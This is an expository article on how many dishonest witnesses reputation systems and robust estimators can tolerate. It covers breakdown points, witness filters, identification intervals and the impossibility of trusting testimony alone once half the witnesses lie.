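# Byzantine-robust aggregation bounds and the limits of filtering dishonest witnesses

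## Witnesses, liars and what a reputation system is asked to do

A reputation system collects reports about how a participant has behaved and combines them into a score, which others consult before dealing with that participant. eBay's feedback scores are the best-known example. Researchers have proposed similar scores for screening out fake files on file-sharing networks and for identifying good contributions to Wikipedia. Participants can be people or programs. Since the reports come from other participants, some will be lies. A seller's friends may praise a bad shop, which is called ballot stuffing, or a competitor's friends may complain about a good one, which is called bad-mouthing.

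Most of the mathematics on how much lying a reputation system can tolerate comes from other fields. Statisticians worked out how far a few bad data points can shift an estimate. Computer scientists worked out when a group of machines can still reach agreement even though some are *Byzantine*, meaning they may fail in any way, including deliberate sabotage. More recently, engineers have met the same problem in federated learning, where many devices jointly train one model and some may send harmful updates. Byzantine-robust aggregation is the usual name for combining inputs so that the result stays usable even when some of the inputs are arbitrary.

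### One seller and 100 witnesses

A shopper considering a seller on an online marketplace asks 100 earlier customers about it. Each has bought from the seller once and answers "good" or "bad". The shopper is the *truster*, the seller is the *target*, and the customers are the *witnesses* (papers also call them advisors, raters or recommenders). The number of witnesses is n, here 100, and q is the probability that an order from this seller goes well. If q is 0.9 and everyone is honest, the truster should hear 90 "good" and 10 "bad", give or take three.

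Those ten complaints come from honest people who had bad luck with a good seller, so disagreeing with the crowd does not make a witness a liar.

Now let f of the witnesses be corrupt, meaning they may report anything. The *corrupt share* is ε = f/n and the *honest share* is α = 1 − ε. With 20 liars among the 100, ε is 0.2 and α is 0.8. The truster has never bought from this seller, does not know which witnesses are corrupt, and may not know how many are.

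### Three different tasks

People who design reputation systems want several things from them, which are easily confused. The most obvious is an estimate of q, or at least of whether q is high enough for the truster to risk an order. *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*, by Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru, measures a system's success by how well its scores predict the quality of future dealings.

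Identification, or working out which witnesses are honest, is a separate task from estimating q. If the 20 liars all report "bad" about a seller with q = 0.9, and the 80 honest witnesses supply about 72 "good" reports and 8 "bad" ones, the truster receives about 72 "good" and 28 "bad". Even knowing the true value of q would not tell the truster which 20 of the 28 complaints are lies. But a truster who knew which 20 witnesses were lying could throw out their reports, average the other 80 and get a good estimate. Identification is also worth more in the long run, because the truster can use the list of liars again with the next seller.

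The remaining task is agreement, which arises only when there are several trusters. eBay computes one score centrally and shows it to everybody. A peer-to-peer network has no centre, so, as Hoffman and colleagues point out, the participants have to converge on a usable answer while some of them try to prevent it. Suppose 90 honest witnesses split 48 "good" to 42 "bad" on a middling seller, and another ten witnesses *equivocate*, that is, tell different trusters different things. They tell Ann "good" and Ben "bad". Ann counts 58 to 42 in the seller's favour and Ben counts 52 to 48 against. Both have read their reports correctly and are close to the truth about the seller, yet Ann buys and Ben stays away. This disagreement is a failure in itself if Ann and Ben must act together, for instance to expel bad sellers from the network.

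### How bad can a witness be?

The mildest corrupt witness adds noise. Its report is unrelated to what happened, because it flips a coin or has a poor memory. Twenty coin-flippers among the 100 add about ten "good" and ten "bad" reports, which obscure what happened but aren't aimed at any particular result.

An independent liar with a fixed method is worse. It may always report "good", always report "bad", always report the opposite of what it saw, or report the opposite seven times in ten. It applies its rule without regard to the other witnesses or to how the truster will process the answer, so with enough history the truster has some chance of learning the rule.

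A Byzantine witness follows no fixed rule. It knows how the system works, coordinates with other corrupt witnesses, and chooses its reports to do the most damage to the particular method in use. It can tell the truth about 50 sellers to build trust and then lie about the 51st, or keep each lie just inside the range that a filter tolerates. *On Robustness of Trust Systems*, by Muller, Liu and colleagues, formally defines an attacker who understands the system completely, opens any number of accounts and makes any recommendations from them. The approach comes from computer security, where designers cannot assume that an attacker will use only the attacks they thought of. The paper also proves that two cooperating attackers can achieve nothing that a single one cannot, provided the system does not treat some users differently from the outset, because one attacker can run many accounts (*Sybil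 identities*) and make all the reports that a group would make.

A Byzantine witness can imitate a noisy witness or a fixed liar, so a method that withstands Byzantine witnesses also withstands those two weaker kinds. Success against witnesses who report at random is no evidence that a method withstands any stronger kind.

Between the fixed liar and the full conspiracy lies the *contamination model*, which the statistician Peter Huber introduced in 1964. Each report comes from the honest distribution P with probability 1 − ε and from some other distribution Q with probability ε, so that the truster in effect draws from the mixture

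(1 − ε)P + εQ.

Q can be any distribution, and in a worst-case analysis it may depend on the truth. If reports can only be "good" or "bad", Q is determined by a single number r, the probability that a corrupt report is "good". Any given report is then "good" with probability (1 − ε)q + εr. For q = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, this ranges from 0.72, when every corrupt report is "bad", to 0.92, when every corrupt report is "good".

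Huber's model differs from the Byzantine case in two ways. First, the number of corrupt reports is random. With ε = 0.2, an average of 20 reports out of 100 are corrupt, but 14 or 26 would be unremarkable. Second, each corrupt report is drawn independently, so the liars cannot look at the honest answers and adjust theirs to fit, as a Byzantine coalition of exactly 20 can. *Using Information Theory to Improve the Robustness of Trust Systems* (Wang, Muller and colleagues, 2015) uses a set-up close to Huber's, in which each witness is honest with some probability and otherwise follows a strategy that gives the truster as little information as possible. The paper leaves collusion for later work.

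### How witness filters work

Researchers on multi-agent systems, in which programs deal with one another on their owners' behalf, have mostly handled lying witnesses with *filters*, rules that discard some reports or give them less weight. *A Detailed Comparison of Probabilistic Approaches for Coping with Unfair Ratings*, by Zhang, Şensoy and Cohen, sorts filters by whether they use the ratings alone or the past reliability of the raters.

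Majority filters use only the ratings. The standard example, by Whitby, Jøsang and Indulska, starts from the beta reputation system, which scores a seller with m good and k bad reports at (m + 1)/(m + k + 2). For each witness, the filter computes the range of plausible seller quality, from the 1st to the 99th percentile, as if that witness's reports were the only evidence. If the overall score falls outside that range, the filter drops the witness, recomputes the score and repeats until no more witnesses are dropped. The filter is stricter with witnesses who have reported more. Someone who claims ten bad orders out of ten is dropped once the overall score passes about 0.34, while someone who reports a single bad order is kept until the score passes 0.9. In the example of the 100 customers, where liars have pushed the score down to about 0.72, the filter keeps all 20 lies.

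Such filters need most witnesses to be honest, and that can fail in ordinary circumstances. If nobody has yet dealt with a seller, the only ratings come from people with a reason to invent them. *The Fallacy of Endogenous Discounting of Trust Recommendations* (Muller, Liu and Zhang, 2015) raises a more basic objection, that dropping a report because it disagrees with the others is confirmation bias. In the paper's simulation, a truster who hears ratings of 0.04 and 0.07 for a seller rejects a third rating of 0.72. But if the same truster has already had a good experience with the seller and heard a middling rating, it rejects the two low ratings and accepts the 0.72. Its belief therefore depends on the order in which the evidence arrives. The paper's proof covers only witnesses who do not collude, so it does not settle what to do about a coordinated group.

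TRAVOS, the model that Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2006), in *TRAVOS*, proposed, looks at the witness's record instead. Suppose a witness rates a seller at 0.7. The truster goes back to the earlier occasions when this witness gave a rating between 0.6 and 0.8, and checks how its own later dealings with those sellers turned out. From these outcomes it calculates ρ, the probability that the true success rate of sellers so rated does lie between 0.6 and 0.8. It then pulls the rating towards 0.5, the value that stands for knowing nothing:

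adjusted rating = 0.5 + ρ × (rating − 0.5).

With ρ = 0.5, the rating of 0.7 becomes 0.6, and with ρ = 0 the witness has no influence. TRAVOS also widens the uncertainty around the rating in the same proportion, which stops a witness from gaining influence by claiming a huge number of dealings. Without that step, a witness who claimed about 10,000 dealings, half of them bad, could pull a well-supported score from 0.66 down to 0.51.

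Regan, Poupart and Cohen (2006), in *Bayesian Reputation Modeling in E-Marketplaces Sensitive to Subjectivity, Deception and Change*, think that discounting wastes information. Their model, BLADE, learns how each witness turns experience into ratings and uses this to infer the experience behind a rating. In their example, a buyer knows from ten orders that one seller usually delivers on time, but a witness reports being unsatisfied with that seller nine times out of ten. The buyer concludes that "unsatisfied", from this witness, goes with punctual delivery. When the same witness is delighted with an unknown seller, the buyer infers that the unknown seller is usually late. The inference is the same whether the witness is lying or just cares about something else, such as the condition of the goods. A witness who answers at random gives the buyer no information, so BLADE in effect ignores that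 witness.

All this depends on the witness being consistent. Regan and colleagues concede that a witness could rate every seller faithfully except one with whom it is colluding. They reply that a buyer will consult many witnesses, so one colluder will have little effect. This argument is reasonable for one colluder but doesn't help against 40.

### Why tests against chosen liars are not enough

The designers of these filters tested them against particular kinds of liars, and the results are informative about those kinds. Teacy and colleagues simulated 20 witnesses who were accurate, noisy or lying, where a liar inverted a seller's true score to "maximally mislead" the truster. An inverted report misleads only a truster who takes it at face value. A truster who knows about the inversion can recover the true score, and BLADE, published in the same year, exploits this. Regan and colleagues also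 used liars who reported the opposite of what they saw, and BLADE's error stayed flat as the proportion of such liars rose from none to all. This is a real success, but against a kind of liar that is unusually easy to correct for. Zhang and colleagues later also tested dishonest majorities and witnesses who flood the system with ratings, though the experimenters chose these scenarios too.

In 2015, Wang and colleagues criticised TRAVOS and BLADE for assuming that witnesses lie in simple ways. In their experiments, both models were overconfident when witnesses lied in the least informative way. Adding that attack to the test suite would not be enough, because the next attacker can read the suite and choose an attack it omits.

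A worst-case bound deals with this by letting the liars see the method before they choose how to behave. Let err(M, L) be the error of method M when the liars behave in manner L. An experiment measures err(M, L) for one method and a handful of behaviours. A guarantee is a proof that, for some particular M, the error stays below a stated level for every L, including behaviours that nobody has thought of. An impossibility bound is a proof that for every M there is some L that pushes the error above a stated level. The damaging L may differ from one method to another, so the bound does not imply that a single behaviour defeats every method.

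The usual proof of such a statement describes two sellers of different quality and a way of lying that makes the reports about both look the same. Any method that relies on those reports will be wrong about one of the sellers, however sophisticated it is and however much computing power it uses. Some of these bounds concern the *breakdown point*, the smallest corrupt share that can drive an estimate to any value. Others concern the *residual error* that liars can still cause below that share, however many reports the truster collects.

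An impossibility bound does not imply that real liars will find the damaging behaviour. Many are lazy or badly organised, and a filter that fails in the worst case may do well against them for years. The bound also depends on its assumptions about what the truster can observe. The truster in the example has only 100 answers from strangers. If it places one small order with the seller, it gains evidence that no witness could have forged, and a bound proved for a truster with only testimony no longer applies.

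## How many lies an average, a median or a filter can absorb

A truster that averages its witnesses' reports gives every witness, honest or not, some influence on the answer. Suppose liars can replace any f of n reports with whatever numbers they choose. *Breakdown and Groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) defines the breakdown point as the smallest share f/n at which the liars can move the estimate as far as they like. Frank Hampel introduced the concept in his 1968 doctoral thesis for the limit as the number of reports grows to infinity, and David Donoho and Peter Huber later simplified it for finite lists.

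### Eleven delivery times

Suppose witnesses report how many days a seller's order took to arrive, instead of rating the seller "good" or "bad", and a liar can report any number. Eleven customers would honestly answer 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 6 and 8. The mean is 4, and so is the median, the sixth number in the ordered list.

One liar can move the mean by any amount. If the customer who waited 8 days writes 1,108 instead, the total rises by 1,100 and the mean rises by 100, to 104. To raise the mean by D days, a liar adds 11D days to one report. The breakdown point of the mean is therefore 1/11 here and 1/n for a list of n reports, which approaches zero as the list grows.

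The trimmed mean drops a fixed number of reports from each end of the ordered list and averages the rest. Dropping two from each end leaves 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 6, with a mean of about 3.9. If two liars both write 1,000,000, their reports are dropped, but they can still raise the mean because the longest honest waits are no longer trimmed. In the worst case, the liars are two of the customers with the shortest waits. The remaining reports are then 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 6 and 8, and the trimmed mean rises to about 5.1. If a third liar also writes 1,000,000, one false report survives the trimming, so the breakdown point is 3/11.

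The median tolerates the most liars. With 11 reports, the median is the one in sixth place. Five liars who write 1,000,000 fill only the top five places, so the median is still an honest report. A sixth liar would fill the sixth place too, so the breakdown point is 6/11. *The Breakdown Point* (Davies and Gather, 2007) gives the median's general breakdown point as (n + 1)/2, rounded down, divided by n.

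| Estimator | All honest | Highest value two liars can cause | Highest value five liars can cause | Liars needed to break it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4 | no limit | no limit | 1 |
| Trimmed mean (two off each end) | 3.9 | 5.1 | no limit | 3 |
| Median | 4 | 5 | 8 | 6 |

Five liars can double the median from 4 days to 8, but they cannot move it arbitrarily far. Below the breakdown point, the median is guaranteed only to lie between the smallest and largest honest reports. This guarantee is more useful when the honest witnesses agree closely. If all their answers lay between 3 and 5 days, five liars could not move the median outside that range.

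### Why one half is the ceiling

If every report rises by ten days, so do the mean, the trimmed mean and the median. It is reasonable to require this of an average, since the answer should not depend on whether customers count from the day they ordered or the day after. Davies and Gather prove that no estimator with this property can absorb more lies than the median. Their proof is short enough to give here for the list of 11.

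Let x be the honest list and T the estimator. Let y be the list that keeps the first five reports of x and adds λ days to each of the other six. Let z be the list obtained by subtracting λ from every report in y. Then z matches x in the last six reports and is λ days lower in each of the first five. Six liars could therefore have turned x into y, and five could have turned x into z.

Since z is y moved down by λ, the shift property gives T(z) = T(y) − λ. The two estimates are λ apart, so at least one is λ/2 or more away from the honest estimate T(x), and this distance grows without limit as λ does. Six liars can produce either list, so T's breakdown point is at most 6/11. For any other n, splitting the list as evenly as possible gives an upper bound equal to the median's breakdown point, which tends to one half as n grows.

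The proof applies only if the liars can copy the honest pattern exactly. Davies and Gather illustrate this with six numbers: 1.5, 1.8 and 1.3, and then the same three with λ added to each. Every estimator that shifts with its data breaks on that list. But they point out that if the fourth number is 1.51 + λ instead of 1.5 + λ, such an estimator can easily be defined that does not break, although the median still does. Byzantine witnesses can copy the pattern exactly, but careless or disorganised liars may leave a mismatch like this one.

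An estimator without the shift property can exceed the ceiling. A rule that always returns "4 days" has a breakdown point of 1 because its output doesn't depend on the reports. A more useful rule is available to a truster who knows that no parcel takes longer than 30 days. It can cap its estimate at 30, so that no number of liars can push the estimate to infinity. The cap doesn't help the truster decide which half of the witnesses to believe when two equally large groups give equally plausible reports.

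### Giving witnesses different weights

Reputation systems rarely count every witness equally. A *weighted median* sorts the reports and adds up the witnesses' weights, starting from the lowest report. The estimate is the report at which the sum reaches half of the total weight. *From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut, 2026) uses a weighted median in a system for cars that warn one another about accidents and flooded roads. Each car rates the others, and a central authority combines the ratings each car receives, weighting every rater by its credibility.

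As long as corrupt witnesses hold less than half of the total weight, the weighted median lies between the lowest and the highest honest report, whatever the liars write. Only liars report values below the lowest honest one, so the sum cannot reach half before that report. By the highest honest report, the sum includes all of the honest weight, which is more than half, so it must have reached half by then.

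Now suppose that every honest witness has credibility c_h and every corrupt witness has credibility c_a. The corrupt weight is below half when εc_a < (1 − ε)c_h, which rearranges to

ε < c_h / (c_h + c_a).

With c_h = 0.9 and c_a = 0.3, the limit on the share of liars is 75%. Among 100 witnesses, 74 liars would have a total weight of 22.2 and the 26 honest witnesses 23.4, so the median would still be safe. Reputation raises the number of liars the truster can tolerate, but their share of the total weight must still be below one half.

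The limit then depends on how the witnesses earned their credibility. A liar who tells the truth for long enough also earns 0.9, which brings the limit back to 50%. If the honest witnesses are mostly newcomers at 0.3 and the liars are established at 0.9, the limit is 25%. In Abasıkeleş-Turgut's system, a rater loses credibility by deviating from the consensus. While the consensus is honest, the liars lose weight and the tolerable share of liars rises. If liars exceed that share, the honest raters become the ones who deviate, and their credibility falls. Abasıkeleş-Turgut also tried multiplying credibility by each car's overall trust score, but the results were worse because the trust scores are also corrupt when attackers are numerous.

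Liars are also unlikely to be spread evenly over the targets. If 40% of a large population lies and each seller gets 11 random witnesses, liars form a majority for about one seller in four. A system can therefore give wrong answers about many sellers even when its overall share of liars is well below half. Weighting witnesses by credibility helps most in these cases, since a local majority of liars may still hold a minority of the weight.

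### Ratings with a top and a bottom

Most rating sites use a fixed scale, such as 1 to 5, so liars cannot move an estimate "as far as they like". We could instead call an estimate broken when liars can drive it to the end of the scale, but this standard wrongly makes the mean look more robust than the median. The mean of 11 ratings equals 1 only if all 11 ratings are 1, so a single honest 4 prevents it. By this standard the mean has a breakdown point of 1 and the median only 6/11.

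A more useful measure is the share of liars needed to move an estimate by a given amount. *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (Le Caillec, van Elst and colleagues, 2026) defines a breakdown function of this kind for combining voters' rankings, where two outcomes can never be infinitely far apart. For ratings from 1 to 5, replacing one of n reports moves the mean by at most 4/n, so a corrupt share ε moves it by at most 4ε. Liars therefore need at least one report in eight to move it by half a point.

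Garcin, Faltings and Jurca (2009), in *Aggregating Reputation Feedback*, give a similar example of a hotel with 100 reviews that average 4.5. Adding 17 reviews of 1 lowers the mean to 4. They then used real reviews, collected from a travel site in 2007, for up to 100 hotels in each of four cities. For each hotel, they added fake reviews of 5 until its place in the city's ranking changed. In Las Vegas this took 5 fake reviews on average when the ranking used the mean, 24 when it used the mode (the most common rating) and 41 when it used the median. A weighted mean that favoured recent reviews was the easiest to manipulate, at about 2 fake reviews, because fake reviews are always recent. In Sydney, where hotels had far fewer reviews, 2 fake reviews were enough to change the ranking by mean and 4 to change the ranking by median.

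Garcin and colleagues give the mode a breakdown point of one half, the same as the median's. This holds when the honest raters are unanimous. But if 40 of them say 4, 35 say 5 and the rest are scattered, six fake 5s are enough to change the mode.

The median is hard for liars to move because it barely reacts to the upper or lower half of the list, but this also hides real differences between hotels. A hotel with 51 ratings of 4 and 49 ratings of 5 has a median of 4 and a mean of about 4.5. A hotel with 51 ratings of 4 and 49 ratings of 1 has the same median but a mean of about 2.5.

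This coarseness is worst with good/bad reports, where the median is the majority verdict. Once one honest witness has had a good order and another a bad one, the guarantee that the median lies between the lowest and highest honest reports rules nothing out. For a seller with q = 0.7, about 70% of honest witnesses report "good". Liars who all report "bad" overturn that majority once (1 − ε) × 0.7 falls below 0.5, which happens at ε ≈ 0.29, well short of one half.

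### What good and bad reports can establish

The truster can work out which values of q fit the reports rather than reach a verdict. Suppose it hears 70 "good" and 30 "bad" from 100 witnesses and knows that 20 of them are corrupt, but not which 20. If all the liars said "good", the 80 honest witnesses gave 50 of the good reports, a rate of 0.625. If all the liars said "bad", the honest witnesses gave all 70, a rate of 0.875. Rates in between are also possible, and nothing in the reports favours one rate over another.

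The general formula comes from turning the contamination model round. With enough reports that chance variation is negligible, the share g of reports that are "good" equals (1 − ε)q + εr, where r is again the probability that a corrupt report is "good". Solving for q gives

q = (g − εr)/(1 − ε).

The truster knows g and ε but not r, which can be anything from 0 to 1. Setting r = 1 gives the lowest q that fits, and setting r = 0 gives the highest. The true rate therefore lies between

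(g − ε)/(1 − ε) and g/(1 − ε),

cut off at 0 and 1 where necessary. For g = 0.7 and ε = 0.2, these are 0.625 and 0.875 again. With a short list, the truster must also allow for ordinary chance at both ends.

*Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data* (Horowitz and Manski, 1992) derives the same interval for the probability of any event under Huber's model. Horowitz and Manski published a version in 1995 as *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data*. They prove that every value inside the interval fits the data, so no analysis of the same reports can narrow it. They also prove that if the truster knows only an upper limit on ε, it can use that limit in the formula. Without any limit, the truster may learn little about q even from a long list of reports.

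Their proof shows that the formula assumes corrupt witnesses are no more likely than others to have had a bad order. If the seller instead pays dissatisfied customers to report "good", 70 "good" reports with 20 lies could mean that as few as 50 of the 100 customers had a good order. If a rival pays satisfied customers to report "bad", the number could be as high as 90. Horowitz and Manski give the interval for this case as g − ε to g + ε, here 0.5 to 0.9, which is wider than 0.625 to 0.875.

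As ε grows, the interval widens until it covers everything. Its lower end reaches 0 when ε ≥ g. Its upper end reaches 1 when g ≥ 1 − ε, which is the same as ε ≥ 1 − g. The reports therefore say nothing at all about q exactly when ε is at least as large as both g and 1 − g, that is, when

ε ≥ max(g, 1 − g).

Horowitz and Manski state the same condition as 1 − ε ≤ g ≤ ε. They place the breakdown at a smaller ε, min(g, 1 − g), where one end of the interval first reaches 0 or 1. At g = 0.7, that happens when ε is 0.3. The truster can then no longer rule out a perfect seller, though it still knows that q is at least 0.57.

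Since g and 1 − g add up to 1, the larger of them is at least one half, so the reports always carry some information when ε < 0.5. Once ε reaches one half, the liars can always destroy that information, whatever the true rate is, by making half the reports "good" and half "bad". For example, if q = 0.9 and 60 of 100 witnesses are liars, the 40 honest witnesses supply about 36 "good" reports and 4 "bad" ones. If the liars supply 14 "good" and 46 "bad", the truster receives 50 of each, and every rate from 0 to 1 fits. At exactly ε = 0.5, the liars only have to report "good" with probability 1 − q.

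Liars who could do this do not always succeed. Suppose 60 of 100 witnesses are corrupt and 90 of the 100 reports are "good". The formula still gives q ≥ 0.75, because at most 60 of the "good" reports came from liars, so at least 30 came from the 40 honest witnesses. Horowitz and Manski criticize robust statistics more generally on this ground: the breakdown point describes the worst that could happen before anyone has seen the data, and the data may rule that worst case out. They would have the truster report the interval rather than a single number, since the reports cannot justify choosing one point within it.

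### The error that more witnesses cannot remove

The interval for good/bad reports has a width of ε/(1 − ε) when neither end is cut off, and the number of witnesses does not appear in that expression. The same thing happens with numerical reports. Suppose honest reports follow a bell curve around the true value θ with a standard deviation of 1, and a share ε of the reports can be anything. According to Cho, Luo and Gao (2025), in *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion*, a truster who knows ε can pin down θ to within an error of order

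1/√n + ε,

and no method does better, apart from a constant factor.

The 1/√n term is ordinary sampling noise. Honest errors fall on both sides of θ and cancel out as reports accumulate. But a truster who asks a hundred times as many witnesses also hears from a hundred times as many liars, whose errors need not cancel out because they can all push in the same direction.

If 10% of witnesses report absurdly high values, the median of all reports falls where 5/9 of the honest reports lie below it, which is 0.14 standard deviations above θ. With 100 witnesses, chance adds an error of about 0.13, so noise and lies matter about equally. With 10,000 witnesses, the chance error falls to about 0.013, but the lies still shift the median by 0.14. No other method can guarantee a smaller error. Two bell curves centred 0.28 standard deviations apart overlap so much that if 10% of witnesses lie, they can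 make either curve look like the other, so any estimate must be off by at least 0.14 in one of the two cases.

The median's worst-case error is as small as possible for a single number, but when reports have many components, taking the median of each one separately lets the errors add up.

More orders per witness help where more witnesses do not. Cho and colleagues consider witnesses who each report how many of m orders went well, and find that when ε is small the lies then contribute an error of order

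ε√(q(1 − q)/m) + ε/m.

For q = 0.9, this expression comes to 1.3ε when each witness has placed one order and 0.04ε when each has placed 100. Nearly all honest witnesses with 100 orders report close to 90 successes, so a lie has to stay near 90 to go unnoticed. This assumes the seller treats all honest witnesses alike. If it serves some customers better than others, their reports vary more and larger lies can go unnoticed.

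### A filter that can settle on a false reputation

A filter is also an estimator, since it turns reports into a belief about the target, and it too fails beyond some share of liars. Sonja Buchegger and Jean-Yves Le Boudec proposed a simple filter, the deviation test, for mobile ad-hoc networks, in which devices pass on one another's data without a central base station. A device accepts a second-hand report only if the report is not too far from what the device already believes. Simulations suggested that the test worked surprisingly well, and Mundinger and Le Boudec (2004) set out to explain why in *Analysis of a Robust Reputation System for Self-Organized Networks*. They extended the analysis in *Analysis of a Reputation System for Mobile Ad-Hoc Networks with Liars* (2018).

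In the extended model, a truster keeps one tally of good experiences with the target and one of bad experiences. Its belief R is the good tally's share of the total. Each new observation is either the truster's own dealing with the target or, with probability ℓ, a lie from a witness. ℓ differs from the corrupt share ε because it is a share of all observations, including the truster's own dealings. Liars always report the worst possible behaviour. The truster always counts its own dealings, but it counts a lie, with weight ω, only if R is already at or below a threshold d. Older entries in both tallies gradually fade so that the truster can keep up with a target whose behaviour changes.

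Suppose first that R is above d. The truster ignores every lie and learns only from its own dealings, so R settles at the true rate q, provided that q itself is above d. Now suppose that R has somehow fallen to d or below. Every lie now counts. On average, each observation adds (1 − ℓ)q to the good tally and (1 − ℓ) + ωℓ to the two tallies together, so R moves towards

(1 − ℓ)q / (1 − ℓ + ωℓ).

If this value is above d, R climbs back over the threshold, the lies stop counting and the truster recovers. If it is at or below d, R stays down. Solving for the point where it equals d gives the critical share of lies:

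ℓ* = (q − d) / (q − d + ωd).

For q = 0.8, d = 0.4 and ω = 1, the critical share is 0.5. Below it, lying has no lasting effect on the truster's belief. Above it, either the true reputation of 0.8 or a false one can persist. At ℓ = 0.6 the false reputation is 0.32, and it persists because a truster who believes it finds the lies credible and counts them. The rule lets belief decide which evidence counts, which is what Muller and colleagues criticised in filters that discount disagreement.

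Mundinger and Le Boudec checked this with simulations of 100,000 steps. With 20%, 40% or 45% lies, a truster who began with the worst possible opinion of the target always recovered to about 0.8. With 55%, 60% or 80%, its belief jumped between the true value and the false one, and spent more time near the false one as the share of lies rose. The jumps happen because old entries fade. Without fading, a run of the truster's own good experiences would count for less as the history grew, and its belief could stay near the false value.

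A lower threshold makes the filter harder to corrupt. Reducing d from 0.4 to 0.2 raises the critical share from 0.5 to 0.75. But the truster then rejects more second-hand reports and loses some of the faster learning they allow. To protect against false praise as well as false criticism, Mundinger and Le Boudec require d to be smaller than both q and 1 − q. A threshold of 0.4 is too high for a target with q = 0.8, because reports of perfect behaviour are only 0.2 away from the truth and always pass.

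The analysis covers one honest truster, and liars who always exaggerate as much as possible. Mundinger and Le Boudec note that such liars are the easiest to filter out, and leave subtler ones to later work. A rough calculation shows how much difference subtlety makes. Suppose that the liar knows R and always reports a value exactly d below it, which the test accepts every time. With ω = 1, the belief settles where R = (1 − ℓ)q + ℓ(R − d), which gives

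R = q − dℓ/(1 − ℓ).

For q = 0.8 and d = 0.4, a liar who supplies 20% of the observations lowers the belief to 0.7, while crude lies at the same rate would have no lasting effect. The damage grows steadily with ℓ, with no threshold that would alert the truster, and reaches 0.4 at ℓ = 0.5, where crude lies begin to work.

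## Why testimony alone fails once half the witnesses lie

The median fails once corrupt witnesses hold half of the votes, and the weighted median fails once they hold half of the weight. No rule that relies only on reports can do better, even if it compares what each witness reports about hundreds of sellers or asks the witnesses about one another. A short proof covers all such rules at once.

### Two worlds with the same reports

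Suppose 100 witnesses have each bought from the same 1,000 sellers. In the first world, witnesses 1 to 50 are honest, and witnesses 51 to 100 are liars who have agreed on a false success rate for each seller. For a seller whose true rate is 0.9, the false rate might be 0.1. Each liar then reports "good" with probability 0.1, as an honest witness would if the false rate were true.

In the second world, the list that was false in the first world is true. Witnesses 51 to 100 are honest and report what they saw. Witnesses 1 to 50 are corrupt and report the list that was true in the first world.

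The first 50 witnesses are honest in the first world and the last 50 in the second. In both worlds, the first 50 describe one market and the last 50 describe a different one, and any given set of reports is as likely in one world as in the other. A rule that takes only reports as input therefore has the same chance of giving any particular answer in both. If it adopts the first group's list with probability p, it is wrong with probability 1 − p in the first world and p in the second. One of these is at least one half, so no such rule can guarantee better odds than a coin toss.

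More reports don't help, because the liars can follow their list for as long as the truster keeps asking, and neither does more computing power, because both worlds fit the reports equally well. This argument also covers rules such as "always answer 4 days", which Davies and Gather's ceiling of one half did not. A fixed answer can't be right in both worlds.

The argument also works with more liars. If 60 of the 100 lie, the honest group is witnesses 1 to 40 in the first world and 41 to 80 in the second, while witnesses 81 to 100 are corrupt in both and praise everyone. The argument fails with 49 liars, because the other 51 witnesses would have to be lying in the second world, and a truster who knows that fewer than half lie can rule that out.

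### Asking witnesses about one another

Computer engineers studied a version of the problem in which the witnesses report on each other. *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems* (Preparata, Metze and Chien, 1966; journal version 1967) considered computers whose parts test one another. A working part always reports its test results correctly, while a faulty part may report anything. Engineers call this the PMC model, after the three authors. *A Distributed System-level Diagnosis Model for the Implementation of Unreliable Failure Detectors* (2022) notes that the model's faults correspond to Byzantine errors.

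Five witnesses report on one another. A, B and C are honest, so they vouch for each other and accuse D and E, who are liars. Suppose D and E vouch for each other and accuse A, B and C. The truster knows that at most two of the five lie. If A were a liar, B and C would have to be liars too, because an honest witness would not vouch for a liar. That would make three liars, so A must be honest, and A's reports show which of the others are honest.

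D and E can't prevent this by changing their reports, whether they vouch for A, B and C or accuse each other, because the truster's reasoning uses only what A, B and C report.

Without C, two honest witnesses face two liars, and the truster receives these reports:

| Witness | On A | On B | On D | On E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | honest | liar | liar |
| B | honest | – | liar | liar |
| D | liar | liar | – | honest |
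| E | liar | liar | honest | – |

If A and B swap names with D and E, the table stays the same, so the truster would receive the same reports whichever pair was honest.

Preparata and colleagues proved that finding all the faulty parts, when there may be as many as f, requires at least 2f + 1 parts in total, and that with that many parts some arrangement of tests always works. *Corruption Detection on Networks* (Alon, Mossel and Pemantle, 2018) proves that when at least half the witnesses may be lying, the truster can't be certain of even one honest witness. The proof divides the witnesses into two sets of equal size, V₁ and V₂, and a third set W that contains anyone left over. In one scenario only V₁ is honest, and in the other only V₂ is. The liars can make every report the same in both scenarios, and no witness is honest in both.

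*The Component Diagnosability of General Networks* (2021) sets out Dahbura and Masson's exact condition for telling two suspicions apart. Suppose the truster knows that the liars are either one set of witnesses or another. The reports are guaranteed to show which set is lying only if some witness outside both sets reports on somebody in exactly one of them. That witness is honest under either suspicion, so the truster can rely on its report. When two witnesses contradict two others, the sets {A, B} and {D, E} leave nobody outside. With five witnesses and at most two liars, any two suspected sets cover at most four people, so there is always a fifth to consult.

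### How many reports it takes

If 100 witnesses all report on one another, they produce 9,900 reports. Someone deciding whom to trust needs far fewer if they can choose each question based on earlier answers. *Knights, spies, games and ballot sequences* (Wildon, 2009) proves that when at most f of n people lie and f is below n/2, n + f − 1 questions are always enough, and no strategy can guarantee success with fewer. For 100 people and at most 49 liars, that is 148 questions.

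The truster first looks for one honest person. It picks a candidate and asks other people about the candidate, one at a time. If accusers come to outnumber supporters, the truster drops the candidate and everyone it asked. At least half of the people dropped are liars, so those who remain still have an honest majority. If 49 people support the candidate, the candidate must be honest, because otherwise the candidate and the supporters would make 50 liars, which is too many. The truster then asks the candidate its remaining questions. Liars delay this strategy most by telling the truth, since a false accusation that eliminates an honest candidate saves the truster a question.

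Reputation systems can rarely choose which questions to ask. They work with reports people have already made, and they need many more of these than they would if they could choose the questions. Preparata and colleagues showed that to find every liar when there may be up to f of them, the truster needs at least f reports about each witness. If fewer than f others report on a witness, they may all be liars, and then nothing reliable shows whether that witness is a liar too. With up to 49 liars among 100 witnesses, this comes to at least 4,900 reports. If the liars are a fixed share of the population, the requirement grows with the square of the population's size.

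### One honest witness more than the liars

Alon and colleagues found that the requirement drops sharply if the truster accepts leaving a few witnesses unclassified. Each witness then needs to report on only a fixed number of others, however large the population is. The network of who reports on whom must be well connected, and a random network with enough links per witness usually is.

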